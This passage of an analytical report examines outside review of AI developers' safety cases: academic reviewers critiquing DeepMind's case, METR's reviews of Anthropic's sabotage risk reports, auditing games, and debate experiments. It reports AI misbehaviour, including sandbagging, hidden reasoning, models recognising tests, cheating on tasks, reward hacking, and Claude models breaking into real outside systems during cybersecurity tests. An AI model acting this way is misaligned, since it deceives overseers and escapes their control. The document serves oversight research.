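The reviewers came from City St George's, University of London, the organisation SaferAI and a governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact. Each worked about a day a week for three months, and together they spent four person-months on the review. Some had never worked on a safety case, but one, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used.

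Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Reviewers look for defeaters at every step of the case. A developer that cannot remove a defeater has to assess the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on the same few. Two reviewers then each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The team also worked out independently how a model inside Google might cause severe harm. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. To counter the developer's confirmation bias, the reviewers started from the position that the system was unsafe.

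The reviewers had the published paper, DeepMind's general safety framework and the public documentation for the model. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They saw no internal evidence and ran no tests on the model.

### One defeater from claim to consequence

The reviewers' most interesting defeater concerns stealth. DeepMind argued by analogy with employees that a model would need exceptional stealth. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

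The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight, and found two. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases people had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, without anyone needing to hide anything.

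Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike because its losses were below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, whereas its claim is about deliberate sabotage. But if an engineer's honest mistake can get past the checks, so might a harmful change that a model had disguised as one, and this would not take exceptional skill at deception. However, companies release huge numbers of updates and very few cause disasters, so a model might have to try many times, and someone might notice. The examples show that "cannot" is too strong, but they don't show how likely the harm is.

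If the defeater holds, poor scores on the stealth tests no longer show that the model is safe, and the argument depends on situational awareness alone. The reviewers doubted that part too, because they thought DeepMind's sources showed only that situational awareness matters for safety, not that a model needs a basic level of it to cause severe harm.

DeepMind could repair the safety case by describing checks that would stop a single bad change, such as sending an update to a few machines first. It could also limit the claim to uses in which the model cannot alter widely used systems. A licensing authority might then approve the model for research but not for work on Android. The defeater would have changed the terms of the approval without anyone showing that the model was dangerous. Finding it required knowledge of other industries but no confidential access.

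### What else the reviewers found

Much of the critique is about terms DeepMind's paper left undefined. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. It did not specify whether "the model" included memory, tools and other software around it. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Gmail. The same test results might be good enough for the research teams but far from good enough for the whole company.

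The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not do those particular tasks reliably, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The safety case may also become outdated quickly. It depends on the AI lacking certain abilities, but developers want their products to have some of them, so DeepMind was in effect working to undermine its own case. The reviewers wanted the company to say what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

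Some of this criticism is harsh for a research paper. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision about the model, but the reviewers judged the safety case as if DeepMind had. In several complaints, they object that the paper did not follow the conventions of a framework Bloomfield had helped write. Other gaps may exist only in the published version, since DeepMind may have kept a full hazard analysis private. The reviewers accept that the shortcomings reflect the state of the whole field.

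DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, and it is unclear whether the review changed the safety case or how the company uses its models. The reviewers had no way to get an answer. They wrote that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent part of their time working out what those documents might contain.

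### What the reviewers recommend

The paper recommends that developers state which decision a safety case supports and which parts of the argument they consider weakest. They should also describe the system, its setting and how long the argument will remain valid. When a developer has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists, explain what it supports and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

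The main advice for reviewers is to do some of the analysis before reading the developer's version. Someone who has already listed the ways a model could cause harm is more likely to notice any that the developer left out. This takes time, and not every exercise was worth the time spent. Two reviewers graded how strongly each test result supported each claim, and they found the discipline of grading useful but did not find the grades directly useful.

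The four person-months covered a single round, with no reply from the developer to consider. Eight people working full time could in principle do the same amount of work within Anthropic's 14-day wait, but some steps have to follow others, and a proper exchange would need several rounds.

### What Anthropic showed METR

Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. The report defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the data used to train its successors. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

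METR had been reviewing drafts since August. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished material it saw, which included:

- the full text of the report
- a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team
- samples of data from the company's tests of the models' behaviour
- the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomy.

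METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic knew of anything that might make the model's written reasoning look more innocent than it was. METR asked the company to let its employees see the answers, then sought interviews with employees who had not yet read them. It was able to interview only one volunteer, and found no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check, but the method is good because it compares a company's official answers with what its staff believe.

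### The checklist answer that Anthropic had to correct

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning is honest. If training penalises a model for writing about bad behaviour, the model may learn to stop writing about it but behave just as badly. Anthropic's report relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so METR asked how much training had penalised the model for writing about bad behaviour in its reasoning.

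Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A duty of candour would not have caught this error, because Anthropic does not seem to have been concealing anything. Apparently nobody had looked closely enough until an outsider asked.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR still thought Opus 4 might hide bad aims out of habit on simple matters, without needing to reason about it in writing, but agreed the risk was very low.

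### What METR disputed in 2026

METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections.

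METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's tests as artificial. If so, good behaviour in those tests would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. METR's own tests, which measured how long a task the models could complete, gave further grounds for doubt. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

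The other objection was that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR re-examined in a review published that May.

Anthropic's private answers to METR settled some points that the public report had left open. For example, the report described an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was good at secretly completing suspicious side tasks, but Anthropic told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

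### The survey of 16 employees

The May review covered the danger of automated research, in which a model could take over scientific or AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing this. In the survey, staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems:

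- The most sceptical answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would be compatible with a risk of 1% or of 45%.
- Five people had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and asked them to clarify, but did not do the same with the others.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
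- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also questioned the survey's reasoning, because a model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could speed up AI development enormously without completely automating research.

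METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An authority deciding whether to license a new model would have no such record of public use and little evidence beyond the developer's report.

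### Who decided what METR could publish

Anthropic decided what to redact from its reports, and METR commented on those decisions. In 2025 METR considered the redactions reasonable. In March 2026 it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five redacted passages with little harm to the company.

Anthropic also had a say over what METR wrote.

| METR's review | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
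|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Review before publication | No changes |
| March 2026, sabotage | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, automated research | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; METR made small changes after comments |
| November 2026, automated research | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

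On this record, Anthropic does not appear to have used its powers to soften METR's conclusions. But a veto can make a reviewer cautious even if no one uses it. METR said the veto was part of the pilot stage and that it wanted to limit Anthropic to redactions.

The October review was lightweight. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic widened METR's access.

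Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and promised that METR would publish its results. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

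The new terms produced a tougher finding, although the public can see less of the evidence for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

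That finding comes from a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been cut and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

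This arrangement is a fair way to protect secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. In a licensing review, the authority could see the same evidence and hear someone argue for the less reassuring interpretation.

### What the reviews changed and what they missed

Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report after METR commented on it, which let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

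METR's involvement also helped uncover a serious incident, partly by accident. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

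The fourth incident was a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. METR reviewed the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 that February and March without knowing about it. Anthropic had not discovered the break-in yet, so METR could not have learned of it by asking about known incidents. In 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents and share them with reviewers. In hindsight, that recommendation looks better than most of the detailed objections to the report's reasoning.

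In a September document on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. Outside review contributed only a little to this change, since Anthropic's own search had found three of the four incidents.

No METR review is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR reviewed it, so the reviews of that model could have affected only what Anthropic did next.

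### Anthropic's internal challengers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team acts much like an internal challenger. Two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the 2025 report, and the company published their review alongside METR's. In a 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that the team and technical staff more broadly could read the passages missing from the public version, and that it would ask reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one risk assessment.

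Like OpenAI's internal advisers, these reviewers work for the company whose claims they examine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, is another possible check. The trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

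### Independence and money

METR's independence is open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

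METR's published criticism is some evidence that it is not merely decorative, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low or very low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was or whether METR objects to the details and always accepts the conclusion. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted the access and could presumably withdraw it.

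It is unclear who paid for the individual reviews or for the work on DeepMind's safety case. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, partly for risk assessments. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially.

The DeepMind reviewers were freer in most respects. They had not agreed to any publication review, and DeepMind could comment on their draft but had no known power to change it. They still worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and took care to keep theirs constructive.

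### Access and the power to test

The DeepMind reviewers could identify what was missing from the argument but could not obtain it. METR could often ask for the missing fact, and a single question led to the correction about training pressure. In 2025 METR still had to take some answers on trust. For example, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the increase in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

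METR also had the advantage of running its own tests. The DeepMind reviewers suspected that the company's tests did not measure what mattered but had no results of their own to compare them with, whereas METR could point to cheating in its own tests. METR's three-week exercise on Anthropic's monitoring went further, because the tester could attack the real safeguards instead of criticising a description of them.

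This access creates a security risk. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case, but a developer would want to know about both incidents before giving an outsider six company laptops.

The DeepMind reviewers were closer in attitude to challengers. They wrote out the case against approval and did not have to balance it with an overall verdict. METR had to reach a verdict, and its most serious objections appear below a headline conclusion that the risk is low. Nobody has yet given a team both METR's access and the DeepMind reviewers' assignment.

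## Experiments on access and on opposing advocates

Nobody knows how many flaws METR or the DeepMind reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety argument. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a flaw or by setting questions whose answers they already know. Some have used these methods to study whether deeper access helps an investigator, and others to study whether an informed opponent helps a judge who knows less than the people arguing.

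### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and a second team tries to find it without knowing how the first team trained the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues helped establish the method in March 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Later that year, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues included harmless models as well, so that investigators who suspected every model would also lose.

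Their game was about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The attacking team trained five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the experimenters confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless. The attackers could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

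The investigators, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still misclassified three of the five models.

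Training was nonetheless the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It also improved some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This would matter less to a licensing authority, which mainly needs to know what a model can do rather than why it scored badly before. DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme relied on poor test scores, and a challenger with permission to train the model could have checked whether those scores were the best it could do.

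The game involved only one team of investigators and five models. The second phase added both time and access, so the results can't separate their effects. The attackers trained their models to fool the investigators, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to an honest mistake. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than real sandbagging.

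Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made a larger comparison by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

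| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that chose the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
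| A tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives, but they did not need access to its internals. Without the helper, the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, and it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from about 40% to 47% on some of the easier models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often left a useful tool unused, could not separate clues from noise, or saw a clue but did not work out what it meant. A more capable investigator might get more from the same access. For now, the result suggests that an authority would gain little by giving a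 challenger the model's internals without the time and specialist staff to use them.

Neither experiment tested access to a developer's records or staff. Such access may matter more, judging by the Carter Page case and METR's reviews. A challenger who can ask how a developer trained a model has an advantage that these investigators lacked.

### Judging a text that only the debaters can read

Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the best-known version, the judge must answer a question about a text that only the debaters can see. A judge who reads only an application is in a similar position, depending on the lawyers for what the underlying files contain.

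Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each debater argued for one answer over three rounds. The judge saw their arguments, along with short quotations that software had checked against the story. For comparison, some judges heard from and could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

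Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with the debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% of the hard questions right, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the questions they had selected.

They also varied how persuasive the speakers were, with an AI as the judge. The judge became less accurate when the single adviser was more persuasive, because the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers, but more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. This is probably the best experimental argument for a challenger. A developer will presumably have skilled people present its safety case, and their skill could lead an authority that hears only from them to judge less accurately.

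However, the result depends on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) add that in the earlier experiment, the quotations alone helped judges more than the quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having two debaters with opposite interests choose the passages, and less from their arguments.

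Kenton and colleagues extended the experiment to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Across the tasks, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. When a text was hidden from them, most judges also did better with a debate than with no help, but they did best when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over no help. An authority that can read the developer's evidence should do so, and would need a challenger mostly to review what it lacks the time or expertise to examine, or to find what the developer left out.

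A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor stand-in for a developer, since most developers presumably believe their own safety cases. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was right 71% to 88% of the time depending on the type of task. Judges found these advisers about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Whether an authority should accept that tradeoff depends on how much worse it would be to approve a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

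A judge can also fail to use a good objection. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts for 12 logic problems that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

### Debates without a hidden text

More recent experiments mostly don't use a hidden text, and their results are more mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser slightly lowered it.

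In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate. A single adviser again produced no improvement.

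This result gives some reason to think an opponent can correct a mistaken belief, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. The debaters had only three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges had no way to check what they said. An authority with weeks to investigate should do better. Carro and colleagues also found that combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. If that holds for officials, they should probably record their own views of a challenge before discussing it.

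The evidence is weaker for letting an AI model read the exchange and decide who won, as an authority short of staff might want to do. In the same study, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Most of the other AI judges showed no clear gain.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), suggests why results vary so much. In their experiments, one AI model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic commented on the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge,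 and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. This explanation is plausible, but five combinations are too few to show that it holds generally.

Where the critic did help, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. However, the critic in this experiment could see the whole problem from the start, whereas a challenger to a safety case often needs several rounds to obtain facts that only the developer has. The result therefore may not justify asking for a single written critique to avoid the expense of a longer exchange.

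The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identify are hard to meet in AI regulation. The challenger has to be better than the authority's staff at spotting a bad argument, and the staff have to be able to test what the challenger tells them. A court can check a lawyer's quotation by reading the document, but checking a claim that a model would behave differently under better testing may require a new experiment.

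### Rhetoric and tactics

Presentation can sway verdicts even when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or an early claim meant to influence how people judged everything after it. These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the right person.

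The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge. The other side's speeches also stayed the same in every version, so nobody pointed out the trick, as a competent challenger would at least try to do. Still, safety cases tend to be long and full of jargon, and experienced officials may be more susceptible to both than they think.

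The challenger can exploit the same weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers accepted when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised the model's best accuracy, from 72.6% to 74.7%.

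In early trials, though, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. People do not learn as these models do, but developers and challengers who appear before the same authority year after year will notice what persuades it. The authority would need some way to check its decisions against what later happened.

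### Why two one-sided investigators can cost less

The speakers in all these experiments are ready to argue from the start. In a real review, someone must first spend weeks looking for evidence, and may not make the effort if nobody can tell how hard they looked. In the economics paper *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that two people who each search for evidence on one side can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral person who searches for both.

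A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an authority can relax the limits on an AI model, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for relaxing them and separate evidence for tightening them. Searching for either kind costs an investigator $30,000 worth of effort and has a 25% chance of success. If evidence turns up on both sides or on neither, the authority leaves the limits alone. It can't observe effort, so it can only base a bonus on its final decision.

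A bonus for leaving the limits alone would reward a neutral investigator who did nothing, so the authority has to offer one for a change in either direction. An investigator who makes only one search has a 25% chance of the bonus. Making both searches raises this to 37.5%, the chance of finding exactly one piece of evidence. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels out what the first one found. For the second search to be worth $30,000, the bonus has to be $240,000.

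Now suppose the authority hires two people and pays one a bonus only if the limits are relaxed, and the other only if they are tightened. Each earns the bonus by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens 18.75% of the time (25% × 75%). A bonus of $160,000 is enough to make each search worthwhile.

| | One neutral investigator | Two one-sided investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $60,000 | $60,000 |
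| Bonus | $240,000 | $160,000 each |
| Chance of paying it | 37.5% | 18.75% each |
| Average cost to the authority | $90,000 | $60,000 |

The neutral investigator costs one and a half times as much because the authority is paying for a search that may make the investigator lose the bonus. An investigator who found both pieces of evidence would also be tempted to hide one. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no bonus of this type would work, since the second search would not improve the investigator's chance of earning it.

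The saving depends on the assumption that the authority cannot pay for evidence directly. If it could verify each finding and pay $120,000 for it, a neutral investigator would also cost $60,000 on average. However, *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the analysis to payment for information and concludes that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

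In an AI review, the developer already has a strong incentive to look for evidence that its model is safe, so the authority only has to motivate a search for evidence against it, which favours using a challenger. But the example also assumes that both investigators are equally likely to succeed and that neither can fake evidence. A developer controls most of the evidence about its own model, and paying a challenger for every refusal would encourage exaggeration. Professional reputation might partly motivate challengers instead, but only if someone who can read the confidential file judges their work.

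### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists who study group decisions have found that a challenger's real opinion can matter a good deal, although the economic argument treats it as irrelevant. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), adapted from a book by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

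In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) write that a devil's advocate in an earlier comparison mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their new experiment measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. It also varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed, and whether that belief matched the role. The sincere dissenter still did better than the devil's advocate. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

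This is a problem for a challenger whose job is to object, because an official may discount an objection from someone who would have objected to any application. But these experiments compared people making identical arguments, and a challenger with access to confidential records can contribute facts that the authority did not have. If the challenger finds a failed test that the developer left out, it hardly matters whether the challenger believes the model is dangerous. British special advocates also take a side because the job requires it, and their work still contributed to the collapse of several control orders.

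Sincerity probably matters more when everyone has the same facts but disagrees about how much risk those facts show. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree with the answer, so its disagreement was itself a sign that something might be wrong. When a challenger must always object, the fact that it objects is no such sign, and the authority has to judge the objection entirely on the reasons and evidence behind it.

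## Which features to copy, change or drop for AI review

No well-known published proposal would give an AI regulator its own amicus or special advocate. The nearest detailed designs are the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose and the licensed verifiers in a bill before the US Congress, both of which are neutral reviewers. Any design for a challenger in AI review is therefore an untested inference from how court advocates and outside reviewers have performed.

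### What makes a stand-in effective

*Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, examines who can check secret government work on behalf of a public that cannot see it. In the United States, this role has traditionally fallen to congressional committees, courts, leakers and whistleblowers. Committee members win few votes for overseeing intelligence agencies, and in 2017 the House committee had about two dozen staff to oversee 107,000 people. Some members avoid confrontation because the agencies might then tell them less. Courts can rule only on cases brought to them, and they tend to defer to the government on security, though Deeks considers the FISA Court credible on surveillance.

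Deeks argued that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can sometimes do better because they have expertise, control something the government needs, and can object without revealing the secret. Britain, for example, would share intelligence in Iraq only if the Americans gave assurances that they would treat detainees humanely.

Deeks was writing about outsiders who check a government, including technology companies. A challenger who checks a technology company can have expertise and discretion but has no leverage, because the challenger controls nothing that the developer needs. The law therefore has to supply the leverage. Following the pattern of the UK rule on special advocates, it could bar an AI authority from approving a model on confidential evidence until a challenger had responded to that evidence. The developer would then need the challenger's work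 to get its licence.

Another problem is that a challenger who misses a flaw in a confidential file may lose nothing, because nobody outside will know. A security company, by contrast, has a selfish reason to question what the government tells it, since it loses customers if it acts on bad intelligence.

Deeks accepts that the government still chooses which secrets to share, and that companies with government contracts may soften their criticism. The counterargument is that officials who expect an outsider to examine their work tend to prepare for it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly classified and Deeks calls the conclusions tentative. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a later work on the government's own use of AI, Deeks recommends relying on both the traditional stand-ins and the alternatives because none is enough alone.

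### The cases compared

| Role | When they take part | Who chooses them | What they can read | Limits on talking to others | Evidence of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Court amicus | New legal questions and Section 702 reviews, unless the judge makes a finding against it | The judge | What the court considers relevant | Can consult other amici if the court agrees | No power to gather any |
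| UK special advocate | Contested civil hearings on secret evidence, among others | The Attorney General; the excluded person can suggest someone | All the relevant material the government holds | Needs the court's permission to send the person anything of substance | Can call witnesses but almost never does |
| Canadian special advocate | Every security-certificate case | The judge, usually following the person's choice | The government's relevant material, with exceptions since 2015 | Needs the judge's permission to discuss the case | Cross-examines the government's witnesses |
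| US Data Protection Review Court advocate | Every case | The judges, from the Attorney General's list | The record of the earlier investigation | Officials check written questions to the complainant | Unclear |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | No formal appointment | Themselves | Published documents | None known | Examples from other industries, but no tests of the model |
| METR at Anthropic | When Anthropic agrees | METR and Anthropic | Drafts and private answers at first; since October 2026, nearly what the company's own risk assessors see | Anthropic can remove non-public information from reports | Its own tests and staff interviews |

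An AI challenger would need both the court advocates' legal right to take part and METR's working methods. The advocates can investigate very little, while METR can investigate a great deal but only when invited.

### How AI review differs from a court case

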